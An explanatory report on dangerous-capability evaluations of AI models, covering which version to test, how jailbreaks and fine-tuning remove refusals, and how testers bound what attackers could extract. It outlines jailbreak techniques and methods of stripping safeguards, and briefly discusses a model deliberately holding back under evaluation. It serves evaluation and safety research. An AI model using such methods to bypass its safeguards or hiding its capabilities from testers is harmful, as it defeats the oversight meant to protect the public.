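# Which version of an AI model to test: matching the removal of safeguards to the threat being assessed

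## The safeguards on a model and the attackers who may get past them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help somebody do serious harm, for example by guiding them through work on a pathogen or finding a way into a protected computer network. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and the results influence how widely they offer it and how heavily they guard it. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write prose, computer code and instructions to other software. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a request into an answer.

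Developers also train these models to turn down harmful requests, and this complicates the scoring, because a model earns no marks for a question it refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, met an extreme case when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. One of its tests covers practical laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Claude Opus 4, an older model from Anthropic, refused over 90 percent of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score cannot reach 10 percent. On the questions it did answer, it outscored GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing and got 64.7 percent. (Those few questions may have been the easier ones, so the high figure deserves some suspicion too.)

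Refusals can determine whether a model scores above or below a developer's own threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship, includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge behind biological weapons. Astra got 63.33 percent right, below the 80 percent threshold that OpenAI takes from expert consensus. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose from 38 questions to 54, or 90.00 percent. Whether Astra exceeds the threshold therefore depends on how those 16 questions are counted. OpenAI adjusted the score of the same run, on the generous assumption that every missing answer would have been right, and did not put the questions to a version without refusals.

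The lower number measures what an attacker can get just by asking plainly, while an attacker who can remove the model's refusals gets something nearer the higher number. To decide which version of a model to test, evaluators therefore need to know what safeguards protect it and which of them a given attacker can remove.

### Inside the weights and around them

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model's weights from external ones that operate while the model runs. The difference matters because a copy of the weights includes the built-in safeguards but not the external ones.

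The earliest safeguard is to filter hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection is in the weights themselves, so an attacker who gets past the other safeguards has less hazardous knowledge to extract. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that sorting such large datasets is costly and prone to error.

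The next safeguard, refusal training, is also inside the weights. The developer shows the model examples of proper refusals and rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Unlike data filtering, it mostly leaves the model's knowledge intact. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, retrained models from Meta's Llama 3 family to comply with requests. Refusals fell sharply, while the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry held steady. A refusal can also include the information requested. In SecureBio's trials, GPT-5.5 would decline to recommend a protein-design tool for a worrying purpose and then list several correct tools.

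External filters operate outside the model's weights. A filter is usually a separate program, often called a classifier, that reads the request or the answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Many products combine filters with refusal training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, reports that the company trained the model on demonstrations of correct refusals, put input filters in front of it, and added a fixed system prompt (standing text at the head of each conversation) to remind the model of the safety policy. The system prompt is hard to classify because it works through the model's own refusals but doesn't change the weights.

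An outside tester may find it hard to tell whether a provider's filter blocked a request or the model refused it. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests to a model. They tried to separate requests that the provider's systems had silently dropped from requests that the model had declined in words. The silent drops reached as high as 78.6 percent, and separating them out changed how the models ranked on expected harm. A tester who counts the filter's blocks as refusals may overestimate how often the model itself refuses, which would mislead anyone who later has to assess the model without the filter.

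Monitoring and account bans are also safeguards outside the model's weights. The provider looks for signs of misuse over time and cuts off the accounts responsible. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to spot this way, for example when a user breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several conversations. Monitoring can also be combined with refusal training, which changes the weights themselves. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

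The last layer is security around the weights, such as encryption, limits on which employees can reach them, and defences against intruders. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tightened access to them. These measures keep people from becoming a more dangerous kind of attacker, one who has the weights, but they don't affect what the model says to a customer.

One common technique for getting past a model's safeguards is the jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts designed to get harmful help from the model without changing its weights. The attacker may write the request in Morse code or in a language that was scarce in the training data, or begin with a string of examples in which an assistant complies. Bengio and colleagues say that many current models resist most well-known jailbreaks but that new ones keep appearing. Repeated attempts also improve the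 attacker's odds. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of success, a hundred attempts would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. For this reason, one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests counts a defence as successful only if the model resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. It means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and it is a common commercial technique. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model on contracts. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse certain requests, but it can also remove those refusals or teach the model more about a dangerous subject.

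### Five versions of one model

A tester can therefore meet the same underlying model in several states. In order of removal they are:

1. The production system, with all its safeguards in place. This is what an ordinary customer gets, though there may be more than one. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a split release in which the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, while a small group of testers has fuller access.
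2. The model with external filters off. This step takes away the classifiers and leaves the refusals. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 in this state, and the model still refused often on most of the protein-design tasks.
3. The helpful-only model, which complies with nearly every request because the developer left out refusal training or trained its effects away.
4. The model after anti-refusal fine-tuning, in which somebody takes the finished model and trains it to stop refusing. The behaviour should come out close to that of a helpful-only model (a developer may even make one this way), but an outsider with the weights can do it too, with whatever data and skill that outsider has.
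5. The model after capability fine-tuning, which adds something. The tester trains the model to be better at a dangerous field of work, on top of removing its refusals. OpenAI calls the combination malicious fine-tuning, and tried it on its open-weight gpt-oss models.

The list is ordered by what the tester has removed or added, and scores do not necessarily rise at each step. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI recorded 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only version. Testers need to measure whether the results follow the list's order.

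Published reports often blur these states. A common vocabulary, which Bowen and colleagues adopt, has only two terms. A "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, and a "post-mitigation" model has been through refusal training or sits behind filters. The second term covers both the production system and the model with its filters off, a difference that matters for some attackers. Developers' own labels can be worse. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often they refused, and that Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests.

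### Attackers, by what they can reach

The choice of which version of a model to test depends first on what access attackers have to it, and then on their skill and money.

The most common attacker is an ordinary user of a guarded service, who faces all the safeguards and relies mainly on jailbreaks to get past them. A customer who is allowed to fine-tune the model has more options. Some developers let customers upload examples and then adapt a model to them, but continue to host it, so the customer never holds the weights. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The developer usually screens the uploads, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening and brought unsafe behaviour back.

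Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it, and run it on private machines where no provider filters requests or bans accounts. The developer cannot recall the copies. A thief or an insider who takes weights that the developer never meant to release is in much the same position. Bowen and colleagues warn that companies which keep copies from before refusal training run a particular risk, since a thief who took one would have no refusals to remove.

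A simple rule suggests itself: test the version that the attacker could end up with.

| Attacker | What still stands in the way | What to test, as a starting rule |
|---|---|---|
| User of a guarded service | Every layer | The production system, with testers trying to jailbreak it |
| Customer who may fine-tune | Filters, monitoring and checks on the uploaded examples; refusals only in part | The model after fine-tuning through the customer's own channel |
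| Anyone who downloads open weights | Gaps left by data filtering; refusals until somebody trains them away | The model after anti-refusal and capability fine-tuning |
| Thief or insider | Gaps left by data filtering, and perhaps refusals | The model after full removal: no filters and no refusals |

The rule is plausible, but every row of it needs argument. For the guarded service, if a team of testers spends a week on the production system and fails to break it, they have learned only what that team could do in a week. Attackers may have longer, and somebody may later publish a better jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues accept that such tests give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause, which is an odd basis for a safety claim. In the last row, "full removal" may not go far enough, because a thief who has the weights can also fine-tune them.

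Testing only the most stripped-down version of a model is enough if that version cannot help with a weapon. An attacker who faces more safeguards should do no better, so there is no need to argue about jailbreaks. But if the stripped-down version can help, the result doesn't distinguish a well-guarded service from a badly guarded one. Bowen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, which both scored between 70 and 75 percent on hazardous chemistry. When the researchers turned some of the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. The set had only 39 requests, and the researchers did not offer it as a definitive safety assessment. The capability scores alone would make the two models look equally risky to put behind an API, but this evidence suggests that o1 was less risky.

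Outside organizations do much of this testing, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as SecureBio and METR. They can buy access to the production system like anyone else, and with an open-weight model they can download the weights and remove the safeguards themselves. For a closed model, only the developer can switch off the filters, supply a helpful-only copy or permit unrestricted fine-tuning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers confined to the commercial product cannot evaluate it reliably, because its guardrails can hide what the model can do.

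Outside evaluators' access to models without safeguards varies. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio helpful-only checkpoints as well as safeguarded configurations. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that outside evaluators mostly worked on safeguarded models. Bowen's team also lacked versions of the leading closed models without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were innocuous enough for the production models to answer with almost no refusals. They treated the scores as a lower bound on what the versions without safeguards could do.

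## What makes a test result an upper bound

A lower bound like the one Bowen and colleagues reported is easy to defend, because once a model has answered a hard chemistry question, no later test can show that it couldn't. People deciding whether to release a model need an upper bound, which is assurance that no attacker will get more out of the model than the testers did. A test can't provide this on its own, because a model that fails a task for one team may succeed for another.

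Developers still treat a model's failures in tests as evidence of safety. They often write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), many of these arguments assume that a model that does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it.

Part of the doubt about this premise comes from chance, which statistics can handle. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a success rate they would find unacceptable, run independent trials, and check whether the model succeeded too few times for that rate to be plausible. Suppose the unacceptable rate is one in a hundred. A model that succeeds exactly that often would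 still fail 299 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so evaluators need roughly 299 straight failures to rule the rate out with 95 percent confidence. But all 299 trials use the same version of the model and the same way of prompting it, so the result doesn't limit how often an attacker with a better prompt could succeed.

The model might also hold back. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint, gives a mathematical argument that tests of behaviour can't rule this out. A model that can tell apart everything its evaluator can tell apart, and more besides, can ignore the extra distinctions and answer exactly as a weaker model would. Evaluators can therefore establish that a model draws a distinction, but they cannot establish that it lacks one unless they assume that it is cooperating. (The proof concerns distinctions, which a model needs in order to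 do a task but which don't guarantee that it can do it.)

In this field, an "upper bound" is a score that a particular attacker, with a particular kind of access and amount of effort, cannot be expected to exceed, not a limit on the model itself. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* distinguishes strict guarantees, which would be almost like mathematical proofs, from probabilistic predictions, where evaluators forecast a range of capability and agree that, say, its 95 percent upper limit must stay below a threshold. All the upper bounds discussed below are probabilistic.

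### The attacker's ceiling and the tester's result

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the closest thing to a published definition. It describes a capability evaluation as producing an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Testers get this bound by replacing the real attacker with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in who is at least as dangerous.

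In this report's own notation, *s(v, m)* is the score that version *v* of a model gets when somebody works on it with method *m*. The method includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the money spent on computation. Training changes the weights, so it counts as a change to *v*.

- The attacker's ceiling, *C*, is the highest *s(v, m)* over every version the attacker can reach or make and every method the attacker can use.
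- The tester's result, *R*, is the highest *s(v, m)* over the versions and methods that the tester had.

The result is an upper bound on the attacker's score if *R* ≥ *C*. Nobody can measure *C* directly, because that would mean trying everything the attacker might try, so the testers have to argue for it from premises:

1. The tested version is at least as capable as any version the attacker can get, whichever method somebody applies to both.
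2. The tester's elicitation is at least as strong as the attacker's, meaning that it gets at least as much out of the tested version.
3. The score tracks real harm, so that an attacker whose model stays below the danger line cannot do the damage in question with it.

The inequality follows from the first two premises. If we take the attacker's best combination of version and method and replace only the version with the tested one, the score cannot fall, by premise 1. If we then replace the attacker's method with the testers', the score again cannot fall, by premise 2. The testers have therefore scored at least as high as the attacker could. Premise 3 is needed to draw a conclusion about danger from this result about scores.

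A surplus on one of the first two premises can make up for a shortfall on the other. For example, testers whose model never refuses don't need to be as good at jailbreaking as the attackers. But testers who rely on a surplus should be able to say roughly how large it is, which is rarely easy.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) names similar assumptions behind AI evaluations, namely that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that their test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real ones, and that they have drawn out the model's capabilities adequately. It argues that evaluators cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. It also argues that regulators who rely on evaluations should require development to halt where the justification is inadequate, though a reader who finds that too drastic can still accept the first claim.

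### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a model takes a test worth 100 points, and the evaluators have agreed that a score of 60 or higher would indicate danger. They chose this threshold before seeing any scores, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends, because a dispute over it does much more damage once the results are in.

| What the testers used | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Production system, direct requests | 5 |
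| Production system, after jailbreaking | 35 |
| Helpful-only model | 55 |
| Model after capability fine-tuning | 70 |

Suppose first that the developer offers the model only as a guarded service, without fine-tuning. A customer can try to jailbreak the model but cannot change its weights. The testers' own jailbreaks reached 35, but a customer with a better one could score higher, so 35 is not an upper bound. The helpful-only model's 55 is a much better candidate, because a jailbreak can at most remove refusals and that model has none. If the testers also gave it good prompts and tools, a customer should not get past 55, and the model passes by five points.

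Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. An attacker can download them and train the model on the dangerous subject, so the relevant score becomes 70 and the model fails. The developer's model is the same as before, but the attacker can now make a version that no customer of the guarded service could make.

A customer who can fine-tune the model through the developer's own channel falls between these two cases. The verdict for this customer depends on whether the developer's screening would let through enough dangerous training material to raise the model's score from 55 to above 60.

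The gap between 35 and 55 also needs explaining, since a successful jailbreak supposedly removes the refusals too. One reason is that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports attacks that reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91 percent, and a few that did not reduce it at all. Testers should not treat such a gap as a permanent feature of the product, because the next jailbreak may leave the model's competence intact.

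### Do altered models bound what prompts can do?

The argument for the guarded service assumed that testers who can alter a model will get at least as much out of it as attackers who can only send it prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used training to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. This is called unlearning, and unlike refusal training, it targets the knowledge itself. They applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight copies of the model during each, and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

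Then they tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed the input, and most of these searched for text that would make the model answer correctly when added to any question. The other six changed the model itself. Two disturbed its internal signals as it ran, one deleted the least important 15 percent of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of them only on harmless Wikipedia text.

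One of the methods, representation rerouting, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Before unlearning, the model scored 70 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Afterwards it scored 26 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. The best input attack raised the score to 28 percent, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent.

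The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The team also compared fine-tuning with an unfamiliar attack supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how that attack worked, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning needed between 1 and 16 passes through the model, while one of the input attacks needed at least 5,120.

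Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can give a conservative estimate of what unforeseen input attacks might achieve, and they compare it to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. This is a good reason to test an altered model even when attackers will only have access to the guarded service. However, the five exceptions to the institute's attack show that this pattern is not guaranteed to hold.

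The experiment has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. All the models descend from a single small one, and larger models may behave differently. The main results concern unlearning. The team repeated the work on nine models that other people had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. How well tampering worked on the first biology test also did not strongly predict how a model would do on the institute's own biology evaluation.

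In the paper's tests on the original Llama model, which had not unlearned anything, the best input attack reached 75 percent and the best tampering attack reached 71 percent. Presumably there was no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover, while well-chosen text still helped the model make better use of what it knew. A tester who alters the model therefore still needs to work on the prompts, because an attacker who has the weights can do both.

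### How hard the testers have to try

Premise 2 concerns this remaining work. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or place it in a scaffold, a program that feeds the model's output back to it so it can keep working. They can also have several copies criticise one another. According to the institute, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its teams follow a checklist that includes a pilot study and a proper baseline, and they report both failed and successful attempts so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

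UK AISI also uses elicitation to model different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject, and how much computation they can pay for. Their knowledge of the subject affects both the prompts they write and how well they can judge the answers. An amateur with a chat window can use only a few of the elicitation techniques, while a well-funded laboratory can use all of them. By testing the same model at several levels of effort, evaluators can estimate a separate upper bound for each kind of attacker. They may find that a model is safe against amateurs but not against professionals.

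Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of the testers with those of the likely attackers. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled, so its best result is a credible upper bound. But no such team can stand in for the entire research community, which keeps publishing better methods. If the model is hosted, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the scores rise. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can still repeat the tests but can't do much about the results.

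At least one developer has written this matching into its safety framework. It says evaluators should extrapolate the resources used for elicitation to those available to the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this element at 75 percent and calls for the company to state what resources it assumes attackers have. Without that information, an outsider can't check whether the testers matched those resources.

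Computation is the easiest of these resources to measure, and testers have often used too little of it. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and an evaluation usually stops after a fixed number of them. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a model's capability depends on this budget. If the score is still rising with the budget when the test stops, it is only a lower bound. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models succeeded 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so extra computation doesn't help on every test.

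The larger budgets are not very expensive either. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, the average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The institute warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could take it across a risk threshold. Evaluators have reason to economise because they run many tasks many times, but an attacker may have only one task. A tester who stops at 2 million tokens to save money is in effect assuming that an attacker won't spend $10. That assumption could easily change the verdict in the invented example, where the guarded service passed by five points.

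METR's early example guidelines (2024) aim to measure the capabilities that would be accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Evaluators should use the highest-performing version they have and treat refusals as spurious failures to fix, since a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. METR describes its own recommendations as somewhat informed guesses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that there is no clear point at which to stop, because there will always be some further way to raise a model's score. An evaluator can only pick a level of effort and state which attackers it corresponds to, so that readers can disagree with the choice.

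### From a score to a harm

Even a perfect measurement of the highest possible score would not establish premise 3, because answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from building a weapon. Jin and colleagues treat dangerous capability as a potential, and say that realized harm also depends on the setting in which people use the model, the user's intent and any filtering of the output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, divides the problem into two in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and external validity is whether the results hold outside the test.

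For an upper bound, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If a test covers only the easier parts of a dangerous project, a model that fails it will presumably fail the whole project, so a low score is reassuring. A high score may mean little, because the test leaves out the hard parts. A low score is not reassuring if the test demands a skill the attacker doesn't need, such as writing code for a job that a person could do by hand. Redwood Research therefore suggests test tasks that resemble the dangerous task or consist of easier pieces of it.

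Scores can also be too high for reasons that have nothing to do with capability. The model may have memorised the answers during training, or a fault in the scoring program may accept wrong ones. If testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, they will find prompts that suit those questions in particular. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends that testers tune on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Inflated scores don't make a bound usefully safer, because nobody knows how large the inflation is or whether it will occur in the next test.

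### Removing too little and removing too much

A tester who leaves on a safeguard that the attacker can remove will underestimate the risk. In the invented example, the developer tests the production system, gets a score of 35 and publishes the weights. Anyone with the right data can then train the model to score 70. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that evaluators who want an upper bound on risk should test models "whose capabilities are not suppressed by mitigations". It also warns that a new technique discovered after a release may reveal that the safeguards were never sufficient.

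A tester who removes more safeguards than any relevant attacker could will overestimate the risk. If the developer in the example applied the 70 to its guarded service, it would hold back a product that no customer could have made dangerous. People who wanted the model for ordinary work would go without it, and the developer might spend its effort on the wrong safeguard. Testers can also overestimate the risk of open weights if they assume attackers have training data or expertise that hardly any attacker has.

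A related objection applies even when the testers have chosen the right version. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), a comment on US government guidance, asked the government to affirm that its recommendations should not dissuade developers from open releases unless there is evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what attackers can already do. If several models that anyone can download already score 70, releasing another that scores 70 adds little risk, so the case for blocking it would be weak even if the upper bound were correct.

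Removing all safeguards is also the wrong choice when a test isn't meant to find an upper bound. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that elicitation does not always aim to find the most a model can do. A test of how often ordinary customers receive harmful advice should leave the safeguards on. The network's guidance asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test, which at least lets readers spot a mismatch.

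When a release is irreversible, it seems reasonable to lean towards removing more safeguards for the test. A developer that withholds open weights out of too much caution can still publish them later, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. This argument is weaker for a service that the developer can change overnight.

The test score measures how much harm an attacker could do with the 70-point version. The chance that an attacker gets that version is a separate quantity, so the version is worth testing even if thieves will probably never get the weights. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the chance of theft over the model's lifetime is 2 percent, and that publication would certainly give the same people the weights. The expected harm from theft is then one fiftieth of the expected harm from publication, although the test score is 70 in both cases. A developer could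 sensibly accept the risk of theft and still decide not to publish the weights.

It needs both numbers to make that judgement. Bowen and colleagues argue that tests without safeguards remain important even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get past the safeguards, because somebody has to prepare for the worst case. If the developer tests only the production system because it thinks theft is improbable, its guess about theft becomes an unstated part of the capability score, and nobody can check that guess or revise it after a theft.

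## Helpful-only models: what they reveal and what they cannot

Developers who want a capability score that doesn't depend on any safeguard usually test a helpful-only model. It can stand in for a jailbroken product, as a helpful-only version of o3 did in OpenAI's testing, but how well it does so depends on how the developer produced it. The process can leave some refusals behind, damage the model's abilities, or change behaviour unrelated to refusing.

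### Where these models come from

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and includes harmlessness training, which covers refusals and other kinds of acceptable behaviour. A developer can make a helpful-only model by saving a copy, or snapshot, of a model that has learned to follow instructions but hasn't had harmlessness training, or by training a finished model to comply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

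Using a snapshot from before safety training means nobody has to undo that training. But the model must already have all its abilities at that point, and there may be no such point. OpenAI describes improvements to Astra's alignment at stages from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, when a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. If safety work starts with the data, it affects every snapshot. A snapshot early enough to avoid most of that work would also lack much of the training that made the model capable, so it would be a poor guide to the worst the finished model could do.

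A model may also learn to refuse without being trained to. In one study of the side effects of helpful-only training, researchers taught several pretrained models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. Some of the models still often refused harmful requests, presumably because their pretraining data contained many chatbot refusals.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training, including helpful-only ones, which it describes as models with their safeguards and harmlessness training removed. That description suggests that Anthropic took something out, but it doesn't include the method. So when a developer reports a result "before safeguards", the phrase may describe how the model behaves rather than when in training the developer saved it.

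### Checking that the model is usable

Evaluators can check a helpful-only model from the outside, however the developer made it. They can send it harmful requests and count the refusals, which should be close to zero. They can also run it and the original model on the same harmless benchmarks, where the helpful-only model should do no worse.

Some helpful-only models fail the refusal check. The side-effects study tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. In the invented example with a danger threshold of 60, a model capable of scoring 70 that refuses a fifth of the questions at random would score 56 and pass. This pass would be more misleading than one from the production system, because readers who see "helpful-only" will assume that refusals didn't affect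 the score.

The requests in the check should come from the same field as the test, because a model might comply with requests about burglary and still refuse requests about virology. Evaluators also need to read some of the answers, since a program that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss some of Astra's deliberately incomplete answers to the biological weapons questions.

The second check is whether retraining has made the model worse at harmless work. If it has, the model's dangerous-capability score is probably too low as well. Not every benchmark shows this damage. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with requests. It got 73 percent of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology right both before and after the fine-tuning. But when it had to answer trivia questions in its own words,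 the quality of its answers, as graded by another AI model, fell from 93 percent to 70 percent.

The loss matters because an attacker working on a weapon would need written explanations far more than multiple-choice answers. It was also avoidable, since the same model's answers scored 92 percent when the researchers edited its weights directly, without any training. The edited model also complied with more of the dangerous requests than the fine-tuned version did.

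Helpful-only Astra scored slightly below the ordinary model on the protein mutation test. The gap could be due to damage of this kind or to chance, and telling which would require comparing the two models on harmless tasks.

### The safety gap and the size of the model

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit FAR.AI, built their toolkit to measure how much a test of the original model can understate the danger. Ideally they would have asked models for real help with weapons and had experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such set of questions and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. They measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

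effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this product for the model without safeguards minus the same product for the original.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, which gave them an answer even when the model would otherwise have refused. To measure compliance, they wrote new open-ended requests with the help of an AI model: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. An automated grader judged whether the model had complied.

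The researchers tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the biology results before and after they fine-tuned each model to comply. The last two columns come from multiplying and subtracting the paper's rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Effective capability, before and after | Gap |
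|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.03 |
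| Qwen 7B | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16, 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

The paper's main finding is that the gap widens with scale. In each family, the gap is clearly wider for the largest model than for the smallest, but it doesn't widen at every step. The Llama 70B model has a smaller gap than the 8B model because the original 70B already complied with 18 percent of the requests. (An earlier 70B version complied with 39 percent, and its gap is only 0.34.) The gap also widens for different reasons in the two families. The Llama originals mostly refuse at every size, so their gap grows because larger models have more knowledge. The small Qwen originals comply with about three quarters of the requests, and much of the widening comes from the larger originals refusing more.

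A tester of open weights who relied on the original model would be wrong by the size of this gap. The error would be large for Llama 405B, because the original scores 0.03 and looks about as safe as the 3B model.

The smallest Qwen model failed both checks. Fine-tuning made it less accurate and less compliant, so the version "without safeguards" scored 0.23, while the original scored 0.38. A tester who reported 0.23 as the worst case would have underestimated what someone could do with the original model, without modifying it.

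Effective capability also depends on the method of removing refusals. After the direct edit to its weights, the Llama 70B model complied with 99 percent of the biology requests, which brings its effective capability to 0.81. The table gives the 405B model only 0.68, although it would reach 0.85 with full compliance. The team didn't manage to make a good edited version of the 405B model, so its score comes from a version that still refused a fifth of the requests. Testers who want an upper bound should therefore try more than one way of removing refusals and keep the highest result.

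Refusals can also disappear unintentionally. To imitate a business adapting a model for ordinary work, Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the models on sets of conversations that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals. The Llama 8B model complied with almost none of the biology requests before this fine-tuning, and with 86 percent after fine-tuning on the larger of these sets.

The product of accuracy and compliance is a crude measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as harmless questions on related subjects. If the model is less accurate on dangerous requests, the product overestimates the danger. A model that never refused and picked its answers at random would still score about 0.25, because the questions have four options. Both model families also date from 2024 and had fairly ordinary refusal training.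 Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning might leave a smaller gap, though Dombrowski and colleagues cite later work that found such safeguards fairly brittle.

### What else changes when a model learns to comply

A model can pass both checks and still differ from the original in ways neither covers. The team with access to Anthropic's models looked for such differences in five helpful-only models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two that others had made from Alibaba's Qwen.

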